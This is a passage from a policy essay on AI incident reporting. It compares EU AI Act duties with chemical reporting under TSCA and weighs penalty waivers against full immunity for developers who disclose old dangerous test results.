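AI developers do not yet face an equally broad duty. The EU requires them to report serious incidents, which normally means something has already gone wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident that would not have triggered the duty under the Act's definition because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. A disturbing result in an internal test could still fall outside both the Act's definition and the guidelines. LawAI favours stronger incentives for developers to report voluntarily.

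AI developers have a narrower duty to report than chemical companies do. A developer that publishes an old test result is therefore less likely to expose an earlier failure to report, so it has less need of special terms from a regulator. But it also has less legal reason to report the result at all. If governments extend the duty to dangerous test results, as TSCA does for chemicals, then like EPA they will have to decide how to treat results that companies already hold.

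They could waive the penalty for late reporting for a limited period while leaving injured people free to sue. More old results would probably come out, though fewer than under full immunity. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could publish evidence that its model was dangerous, keep selling the model and owe nothing to the people it harmed.
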